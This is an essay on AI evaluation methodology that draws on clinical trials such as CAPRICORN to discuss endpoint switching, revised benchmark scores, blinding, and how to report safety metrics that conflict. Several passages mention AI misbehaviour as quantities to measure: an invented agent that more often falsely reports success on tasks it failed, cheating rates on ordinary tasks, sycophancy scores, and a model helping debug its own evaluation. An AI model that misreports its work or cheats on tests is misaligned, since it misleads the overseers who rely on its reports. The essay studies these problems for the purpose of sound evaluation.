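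Even an innocent change can raise the rate of false findings if investigators have already used the old endpoint to decide when to stop. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, studied this problem using ACTT-1 as their model. A trial that stops early because the old endpoint looks good tends to stop when chance has inflated that result, and chance will probably have inflated a correlated new endpoint too. In simulations where investigators changed the endpoint after the trial had ended and the correlation between the endpoints was 0.7, an ordinary test of the new endpoint had a false-positive rate of up to 4.2% instead of the intended 2.5%. Adjusted thresholds brought it back to about 2.5%. The company with the deception test would have the same problem if it checked the judge rate after every batch, stopped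 when the rate looked good, and then switched to the human rate on the same transcripts.

The method of Yarahmadi and colleagues applies only if the trial's own data did not influence the decision to change the endpoint and the investigators were already collecting data on the new one. Otherwise, they need a new trial to collect those data. AI evaluators who keep their transcripts can compute almost any metric later, so they can switch easily but have no excuse for not reporting the old metric.

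### Carvedilol: an honest change that cost a trial its result

The CONSORT guideline's example of a properly declared change comes from CAPRICORN, a trial of the beta blocker carvedilol in 1,959 patients whose hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack. Death from any cause was originally the only primary endpoint. According to the American College of Cardiology's *CArvedilol Post-infaRct survIval COntRolled evaluatioN* (2010), the steering committee added a second, death or hospital admission, after a masked interim analysis showed that the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

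The committee then had to divide the 5% error allowance between the two endpoints. It gave 4.5% to the combined endpoint and 0.5% to deaths (Coats, 2001, *CAPRICORN*).

| Endpoint | Carvedilol (975 patients) | Placebo (984 patients) | p-value | Original threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 116 (11.9%) | 151 (15.3%) | 0.031 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Death or cardiovascular admission | 340 (35%) | 367 (37%) | 0.296 | None (secondary) | 0.045 |

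Deaths fell by about a quarter, but the trial failed on both endpoints. Under the original plan, the p-value of 0.031 for deaths would have been a success, although the trial might not have produced the same p-value under that plan. *Effect of carvedilol on outcome after myocardial infarction* (2001), the trial's main publication, explains that the investigators followed patients until enough primary endpoints had occurred. With deaths as the only primary endpoint, the trial might have run longer.

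The combined endpoint had 707 events compared with 267 deaths, which should have made a difference easier to detect. But it failed to show one, which Coats blames on the many hospital admissions for non-specific chest pain that added events while obscuring much of the treatment's effect. Coats thought the benefit convincing and the target for deaths "punitive and unachievable", and wanted steering committees to think very carefully before changing a major trial's endpoint.

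Others would hold the trial to its plan. Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* discusses CAPRICORN as a trial that missed its primary endpoint and had a surprising result on another outcome. It gives no firm answer but leans towards "first do no harm", meaning that a therapy's supporters should prove on the primary endpoint that it works.

The FDA approved carvedilol for this use, although Coats had predicted that it would probably not get a licence in the United States or the European Union. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim* reports that the agency's advisers also considered other carvedilol studies and experience with other beta blockers. The new label cited a 23% reduction in the risk of death without mentioning that the result had missed its threshold, which the newsletter gives as 0.004. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*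 for the drug still lists the use. The approval seems reasonable because it rested on more than one trial, but doctors should have been able to learn about the missed threshold from the label. Similarly, the abstract of the trial's main publication names only the combined endpoint as primary and doesn't mention the change.

CAPRICORN shows that blind, declared changes don't always favour the investigators. But its reason for changing its endpoint seldom applies to AI evaluations, because a company that finds too few persistent lies in 500 tasks can generate 3,000 more. It should do that before switching its metric to a more common but milder kind of deception. Tests with human participants are the exception, because repeating one costs about as much as a small clinical trial.

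### Claude Opus 4.6 and the saturated tests

One of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy in early 2026 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company who works remotely. Anthropic had built a set of automated tests to show that its models were below this level. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes these results:

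| Test | Opus 4.6 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Set of small research projects, weighted score | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Speeding up low-level code, best result with the standard setup | 190 times | 100 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times | 4 times |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower error is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases passed | 65.8% | 90% |

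With an experimental setup, the model made the low-level code 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated and no longer helped rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It reported them "for completeness" and expected to discontinue them. In the biology part of the same card, it left out tests that had saturated with the previous model, so readers can't track those scores beyond that model.

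The judgement then rested mainly on a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven said no, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary reports that 0 of 16 thought the model could do it.

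The five may well have misunderstood the question. But Anthropic didn't check whether the eleven who said no had also misunderstood it, so it corrected errors in only one direction. Even if the result of 0 of 16 is accurate, the sample is small. If the 16 were chosen at random, up to 17% of all technical staff could hold the opposite view.

Anthropic gave several reasons for relying on the survey. It thought measuring a model's effect on real work could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. Staff described persistent weaknesses in the model, including difficulty managing week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity and weighing the organisation's priorities. A separate review of how staff used the model found many real tasks that it failed but a new researcher would have found straightforward. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually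 easy to automate, while this one included people in general research and maintenance roles. The reason for this change is sensible, but the new answers aren't comparable with the old ones.

The company admitted that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to the standard its policy requires once a model crosses the threshold, and it already had the required security in place. The disputed judgement therefore had less practical effect than critics might suggest.

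Outside critics objected to the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, agreed with the release but argued that the survey asked the wrong question, because ruling out a danger requires showing that it is very unlikely, and someone who gave it a 10% chance would still have answered no. He asked how many yes answers would have made Anthropic decide differently, and wondered whether the follow-up had just reminded five people how important it was not to say yes. He also quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the decision "totally against the spirit" of the original policy and thought that the company's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, called the decision "objectively nuts" but had some sympathy for Anthropic, because almost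 nobody was pressing it or its competitors to act differently.

Anthropic can fairly answer part of this criticism. It had designed the thresholds to rule the danger out, and for the research projects it had specified that a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. A score of 0.612 did not by itself show that the danger was present. But Anthropic never defined that scrutiny. By its own account, it had no prespecified threshold for the survey and would "broadly expect" many yes answers from a model that could replace a researcher. The previous model had already scored 0.604 on the research projects, so Anthropic knew it would need other evidence. Before asking anyone, it could have set the number of yes answers that would count and the rules for following up.

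The same card contains a better-documented change. In a trial where experts used the model to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, Anthropic had registered a warning threshold of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, so the result is the same under either threshold, and readers can check this because the card gives both. It is unclear from the card whether Anthropic had seen the new results when it changed the threshold. Participants also had three days for the task, compared with four in the previous model's trial, so the rise from 5.6 errors to 6.6 isn't good evidence that the new model was less helpful.

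Anthropic wrote in February that models would probably cross the researcher threshold in the near future. In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and that it based this on expectations of future models, not observations of current ones. This threshold concerns the pace of progress, not whether models can replace a researcher, so the disclosure doesn't settle whether the February prediction was right.

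### The revised scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra in a blog post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026. It withdrew the post and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

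| Score | Model | First figure | Changed to | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | Back to 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | Back to 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | Back to 83% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's version (hacking) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI considered reverting |
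| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles) | GPT-6 Astra | 98.6% (draft for the press) | 99.99% | |

With the temporary figures, Astra's hallucination rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, while its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and then settled at about 15.

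OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the surrounding software and the particular run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It specifically explained one change by saying that Sol's 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. For ARC-AGI-3, it pointed to the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test and had measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools. With the standard tools, Astra scored 63%. OpenAI said it could not disclose why it withdrew the first version of the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Forlini reports no specific explanation for the hallucination rates.

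Not all the changes favor Astra. Both Claude models scored higher in medicine, and Sol's higher hacking score made Astra's progress look smaller. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he wasn't surprised, because settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a number. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They noted that a company can rerun tests quickly and that higher scores help its marketing. They also found that the system card had barely any detail about the hallucination test and omitted the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is larger than the noise that OpenAI described.

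A disclaimer on the post states that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning each model's best result across the settings that control how long it reasons. The choice of reporting rule can change which company ranks first. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort and 62.7% at the next setting down. Anthropic kept 59.5% in its main table and put 62.7% in a footnote. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.6%, so Opus 4.6 ranks below it under Anthropic's rule but above it under OpenAI's. Reporting the maximum is the cautious choice for tests of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic does so for many of them. But for a safety score such as the hallucination rate, choosing the best setting makes the model look safer than most users will find it.

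### Changes to the wording of safety policies

A developer can also change the commitment attached to a test without changing the test. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the policy then in force didn't publicly define ASL-4 and no longer contained the promise.

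Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because, after a revision in October 2024, the levels referred to sets of safeguards and the company no longer had to define later levels in advance. It denied that it could update its commitments at any time, since the chief executive and another officer must propose changes and the board must approve them. After publication it added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", detailed tests for an approaching danger, which the new policy lacked.

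Lovely also corrected the article. The main version history didn't highlight the change, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it, so "quietly" in the title is only partly fair. One reader questioned whether Anthropic had broken even the old promise, because it had adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that the model required them.

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic first described an earlier promise as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, then changed this to "all future frontier models". The added word narrows the stated commitment, but the new wording matches the original promise, and the changelog gives both versions with the date. Developers should record policy revisions in the same way, where readers will see them. A developer that revises its policy during an evaluation should also publish the verdict under both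 versions, because everyone at the company will know which model the new wording would let through.

### Blinding when developers can rerun the test

Investigators in a drug trial can usually keep the results hidden until the end, but an AI developer sees results all the time. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 throughout its training, so by the final evaluation its staff had a good idea of how the model would score. Anyone who changes a metric at that point can guess whether the change will raise or lower the score.

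Reruns make this worse. If a company repeats the whole test on new tasks up to ten times and reports the first run that the agent passes, an agent that should fail can have a 40% chance of passing, just as ten independent metrics give a 40% chance of a false finding. Pooling all the completed runs reduces the problem, but the company would also need the stricter thresholds for checking results repeatedly.

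The model being tested may also be used to change the test. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software and analyse the results. The company didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, since it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous hidden goals, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Using a different model for debugging would be a simple precaution.

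Developers can't restore full blinding, but they can get some of its benefits. The easiest way is to hide the scores while the test is running. The software can show evaluators the crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers they need to notice a fault, and keep the deception rates in a file that nobody opens until the runs are complete. If the system logs every time someone opens that file, the company also has a dated record of the unblinding.

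To repair a grader, evaluators can look at pooled results, as CAPRICORN's board did when it examined overall mortality. A colleague mixes the two agents' conversations and removes the names. The evaluators can see that the grader flags 3% of conversations and misclassifies jokes, but not which agent made the jokes. They rewrite the grader's prompt and freeze it before the colleague restores the names. Pooling hides the size of the difference between the agents, which would be visible if the conversations were labelled A and B. It works less well if one agent has a recognisable style, so the readers should be people who haven't worked with either agent.

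A staged plan can also cover repairs. The company might name a second judge in the plan and commit to switching to it if human readers disagree with the first on more than 10% of the 300 conversations they check.

If someone has already seen the results, the best remedy is to register the new metric and then test both agents on another 3,400 tasks. The company should number every run, including abandoned ones, and report the total. That total is much more believable if an outside evaluator holds the log or performs the final run.

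### How to classify a change

More than one row of the table can fit, and in that case the earliest one applies.

| What happened | Class | How to treat the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report leads with a new metric and doesn't mention the change | Outcome switching | Go back to the planned metric. If it is missing, treat the claim as unsupported | Costly deception reported as if planned |
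| A published score changes and the developer doesn't explain what differed | Unexplained revision | Rely on neither number until the developer gives the conditions | Astra's hallucination rate |
| Someone finds a harm that nobody planned to measure | New hazard | Report it at once and let it block a release. Measure its frequency on new tasks and keep the planned metrics | A new kind of lie in a transcript |
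| The change comes before the first run | Amendment | Make the new metric primary and publish both versions of the plan | A reworded question after a pilot |
| The change comes later, from people who haven't seen results by group | Blind change | Make the new metric primary and report the old one beside it | ACTT-1, CAPRICORN |
| A grader or piece of equipment was faulty, and one correction rule covers every affected run | Correction | Use the corrected score and print the original | BrowseComp |
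| The developer moves a pass mark between rounds of testing | New threshold | Give the verdict under both pass marks | The virus protocol trial |
| A model exceeds a test meant to rule out a danger, and the developer turns to other evidence | Failed rule-out | Report that the test no longer rules out the danger. Treat the other evidence as a judgement unless its pass mark came first | Claude Opus 4.6 |
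| The evaluators chose the new metric after seeing the results, and say so | Post hoc analysis | Treat it as exploratory until a run on fresh tasks confirms it | A switch from the judge rate to mean severity |

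## Reporting metrics that disagree

Evaluators can follow their plan exactly and still get conflicting results. In the first deception test, two metrics improved, two got worse and one didn't change. The primary endpoint determines the main claim, but readers still need to know how to interpret the other results.

### An AI trial with two possible headlines

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology produced this kind of conflict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model the work of making a virus, though the trial used a harmless one. The investigators randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind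 and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous topics switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, chose it because someone who fails at any of them can't make a virus from start to finish.

| Endpoint | Status | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
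|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Primary | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | Secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Secondary | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | Secondary | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | Secondary | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
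| Pipetting | Warm-up task | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture, full attenders only | Supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, from a pooled model | Post hoc | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | |

Using correct numbers, one newspaper could report that AI gave beginners no advantage in making a virus, while another could report that beginners with AI did significantly better at growing cells and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the investigators tracked.

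The reassuring headline result rests on nine successes, four in the AI group and five in the internet group, which had no AI. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%. The investigators had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so they thought about 75 people per group would be enough. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated, predicting 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

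The trial ruled out the effect that the investigators had planned for when that effect is expressed as a difference, but not when it is expressed as a ratio. They had assumed a gain of 21.6 percentage points, which is outside the 95% interval for the difference (-9.9 to +6.9 points). Expressed as a ratio, their assumption was that AI would make success 2.15 times as likely, which is inside the interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not enable a fifth of beginners to do the work, but it can't exclude the possibility that AI doubled a low success rate, which would matter if many people tried.

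The evidence for the alarming headline is also weak. The p-value of 0.025 comes from the 128 people who met the attendance rule. Of the 25 people left out, 13 had used AI and 12 had not, and only two in each group had succeeded at cell culture. Excluding them raised the AI group's success rate by 11 points and the other group's by 7. Attendance was determined after randomisation and AI may have affected it, so the remaining groups are no longer purely random. Hong and colleagues also tested only for a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05. They didn't correct for testing four secondary endpoints because each measures a different skill. Holm's procedure would require a p-value of 0.0125 or lower for the strongest of the four. Skipping the correction is reasonable when looking for warning signs, but it makes a "significant" result weaker evidence.

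The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Someone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, and the same 153 people account for all of the steps. If the steps were separate coin tosses, a split at least that lopsided in AI's favour would happen about once in 180,000 tries. Hong and colleagues instead modelled how far each person got, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. The tally also seems to depend on how the steps are divided, since Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead at 16.

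Hong and colleagues changed parts of their plan before unblinding, so they had no way to favour either group. The statistical analysis plan, which they registered after the trial had begun, replaced the original test with one that suits very small counts. After the laboratory work ended, they also cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark reliably. Virus production is part of the primary endpoint, and the main results table uses only the new pass mark, so it doesn't show how many people would have passed under the old one.

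The results support a more limited claim than either headline. Access to mid-2025 models did not produce the large increase in success that the investigators had planned for. It may have helped beginners modestly with individual tasks, especially cell culture, but the trial was too small to show whether it helped them complete the whole sequence.

### Whether beginners were the right people to test

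Critics of the trial argue that it should have studied people with biology training instead of beginners. Trained people can ask a model better questions and notice its mistakes, so a new model will probably help them before it helps beginners. A safety policy triggered only when beginners succeed would then take effect too late. Past attackers also had relevant training. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with science degrees, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefence researcher.

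The usual reply is that beginners vastly outnumber experts. Even if very few people want to cause mass harm, most of those who do will have no laboratory training, so a small improvement among beginners could add more capable attackers than a large one among experts. Both arguments are plausible, and they concern different populations. The trial's result doesn't apply to graduate students, and a developer shouldn't cite it as evidence about them.

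Testing experts is harder because their experience varies widely. In a crossover trial, each expert would do one task with AI and a similar one without it, and half would start with AI. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between people, although what experts learn in the first task may affect how they do on the second.

Other limits matter for a safety claim. Participants could read online forums but not ask questions there, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models are also well over a year old.

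### When the test changes the ranking

David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows a different kind of disagreement. The same models look safer or less safe depending on how the questions are asked. A scaffold is software around a model that splits up its work, gives it tools or checks its answers. Gringras tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy. He registered the main hypotheses in advance, collected 62,808 records and analysed 60,112 of them.

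In a smaller experiment, he gave five of the models 220 questions in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended. The open-ended format raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. On a general knowledge test, it lowered the score by 9.2 points.

| Model | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, written | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, written |
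|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.2% | 97.5% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0% | 99.2% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 42.1% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.2 ranks last on bias and first on sycophancy when the questions are multiple-choice, but Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on sycophancy when models write their own answers. A developer could report only the format in which its model does better and call the result a sycophancy score.

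The formats also use different graders. A program picks out the letter of a multiple-choice answer, while another language model judges written answers, so the gaps combine the effects of format and grader. The lower general knowledge score suggests that the judges weren't lenient everywhere, but they may still have been lenient on particular benchmarks, because each one had its own grading instructions.

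Averages across models can hide even larger differences. The map-reduce scaffold divides a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers. Across five models, it changed the sycophancy score by an average of only 0.4 points. That average is almost no use to a customer who uses one of these models, because Claude Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better.

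Some early claims about this study were too strong. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version of the results, Gringras wrote that safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. He put the reliability of any combined safety score at 0.000, on a scale from 0 (the score can't consistently tell models apart) to 1 (it does so perfectly). The October 2026 version of the paper gives 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with both a useless score and a very good one.

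The original ranking also contained a serious error. Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers to 93.5% of the bias and truthfulness questions but seemed to come last on sycophancy, with only 6.0% of its answers resisting the user's opinion. However, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered all 2,000 of the sycophancy questions, so the two scores came from different models. Gringras removed those answers in the revision.

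### Finding out why metrics disagree

Evaluators should find the cause of a disagreement between metrics before deciding how to report it. A disagreement can have more than one cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The intervals are wide and overlap | Test the difference between the two results, then run more tasks |
| Different constructs | The gap remains with more data and a good grader | Write down the claim that each metric supports |
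| Subgroups | The average barely moves, but groups move in opposite directions | Report each model or category that the plan named |
| Faulty grader or equipment | The gap appears mainly in one answer format or one batch | Read raw answers without knowing which model wrote them |

Noise explains more disagreements between metrics than people expect. One result being significant and another not doesn't show that the two differ. In the laboratory trial, the ratio was 0.79 for the primary endpoint and 1.25 for cell culture. Allowing for their intervals, and treating them as independent, the two ratios are only about 0.7 standard errors apart. Both are compatible with the same modest benefit, even though they seemed to support opposite headlines.

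If noise can't explain a gap, the metrics may be measuring different things. One of Gringras's scaffolds has a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer for bias and other faults. Some of the bias questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the safe response is to say so. The critic raised the score on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage does give the answer. A report that the critic "reduced bias" would leave out this drop in accuracy. The competing metrics for patching and circuits in interpretability research raise the same difficulty.

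Subgroups are easy to misuse because there are so many of them. ISIS-2, a large heart attack trial published in 1988, found that aspirin saved lives. To warn against trusting subgroup results, its investigators divided the patients by star sign and found that aspirin seemed slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra. The opposite changes in Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 are much more credible than the star sign result because Gringras had planned to test whether scaffolds affect models differently, and each change rests on about 500 questions. Hong and colleagues looked for groups of participants whom AI helped more, such as those with prior biology experience, but found no good evidence of any.

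Grading errors can produce false findings. Gringras at first detected refusals with a program that searched for typical phrases. Compared with the language model judge he had registered, this program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A bug in the program that extracts answers also produced a false gap of 48 points. The scores had looked normal enough on their own, and he found the bug by reading the answers next to them.

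The map-reduce scaffold shows why evaluators should also check what the model saw. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, but part of that drop seems to have come from missing answer options rather than from models becoming less safe when the work was split. Gringras logged the prompts and found answer options in only 8 of the 423 sent to the separate workers. Some of the other questions never had options, but many had lost them when the scaffold divided the work. When he put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss. Llama 4 recovered none, so missing options can't be the whole explanation.

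Even how unreadable answers are scored can change the sign of a result. With a scaffold that lets the model use simple tools, Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable answers to 3.4% of the multiple-choice questions, up from 1.0%. Its safety score falls by 1.6 points if these answers count as unsafe and rises by 0.6 points if they are excluded. Gringras reports both figures. The first is more relevant to someone who has to rely on the system, and the second to someone studying how the model reasons.

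### One table, with the claim beside each number

The report should list every planned endpoint in one table, in the plan's order, with each endpoint's result, uncertainty and status. Suppose the company runs its registered deception test on 3,400 tasks and gets the results below. These results are invented and the intervals are approximate.

| Endpoint | Status | Old agent | New agent | Change (95% interval) | What the company can claim |
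|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence rate | Primary | 2.0% | 2.1% | +0.1 points (-0.6 to +0.8) | No worse, by the 1-point margin |
| Judge rate | Secondary | 10.0% | 8.5% | -1.5 points (-2.9 to -0.1) | Probably fewer flagged conversations |
| Human rate | Secondary | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0 points (-1.2 to +1.2) | No clear change |
| Mean severity | Secondary | 0.9 | 0.7 | -0.2 (-0.3 to -0.1) | Lower average score from the judge |
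| False-success rate | Secondary | 25% | 30% | +5 points (+1 to +9) | Probably hides more of its failures |

The primary endpoint supports only the claim that the new agent is no more likely to repeat a false statement when the user questions it. The company can announce that result, but not that the agent is "more honest", because the persistence rate doesn't measure honesty in general and one of the other metrics got worse.

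Counting how many metrics improved would be a misleading way to judge whether honesty improved. Two of the secondary metrics improved and one got worse, but both that improved rely on the same judge model. If the judge misses a new style of lie, both will be wrong in the same direction. A company could also inflate the count by adding a third metric based on the judge's scores.

The most useful summary puts the conflict in words:

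> The new agent passed its primary test. The judge flagged fewer of its conversations, but human readers saw no overall change. When the new agent failed a task, it was more likely than the old one to report success.

The company should put the last sentence in its announcement as well as in the system card. It should also give the rate on the tasks both agents failed. Evaluators can add other analyses below the planned ones if they label them exploratory, but they should keep the planned row even when they think an exploratory metric is better.

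### Averages and safety indices

Readers often want a single score. The simplest is an average, which lets a good result on one test offset a bad result on another. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, averages six tests of risky behaviour in its Risk Index, which runs from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. On such a scale, a model that scores 10 on every test gets the same result as one that scores 0 on five tests and 60 on the sixth, though the second model may be much more dangerous if the sixth test concerns biological weapons.

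Weights can reflect which errors matter most, but someone has to choose them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. If it counted only refusals, a model could come first by refusing everything. The index gives more weight to refusals, and it leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

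The choice of weights can decide the ranking. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 95%. In a simple weighted average, the first model wins only if refusing harmful requests makes up more than about 71% of the score. A developer who knows both models' results can easily find a plausible argument for weights that favour its own model. An outside organisation can remove most of this freedom by publishing its weights before testing new models, although the ranking still reflects the organisation's priorities.

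Some indices grade companies rather than models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), independent experts grade the practices of nine companies in six domains. The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and also shows the scores for each domain. Those domain scores are worth reading because an A and an F average to a C. A company's grade can also be better or worse than its models' behavior would suggest.

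Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reports each benchmark separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attempts to get help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeed 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and the model cheats in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%. Astra does better on all three measures, so ranking the two models on them doesn't require weights.

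Even these separate scores contain averages. The cheating rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 8.0% by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23.

### Worst-case rules

Under a worst-case rule, such as requiring a model to pass every safety test, the model's worst result determines its verdict, so strength in one area can't hide a dangerous weakness in another. This suits release decisions where one failure can cause harm that no other result could make up for. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reasons similarly in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which presents a minimum standard that every developer's safeguards should meet.

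The rule needs a separate limit for each metric, set in advance for that harm, so that evaluators can compare how far each result is from its limit. If they compare raw scores and take the lowest, they will usually pick the hardest benchmark. In Gringras's format experiment, every model scores lowest on sycophancy, but a rate of 75% on sycophancy may not be comparable to a rate of 90% on bias.

Worst-case rules are also sensitive to noise, because even when all categories are equally safe, one will look worst by chance. Evaluators should therefore rerun the worst category on fresh tasks before reporting its rate. For a severe harm, they should treat the first result as a warning while they wait for the rerun.

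### Specification curves

A specification curve shows how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Analysts list the reasonable options for each choice, run every combination and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. Underneath, they mark which choices produced each estimate, so readers can see whether, for example, all the low values come from one way of treating refusals. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment are much like this, but they vary the experiment as well as the analysis.

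Gringras's main curve has 18 versions, which differ in their benchmarks, models and treatment of unreadable answers. The map-reduce effect is significant in all 18, so it doesn't depend on those choices. But every version used the same flawed prompts, so comparing them couldn't reveal that missing answer options caused much of the effect.

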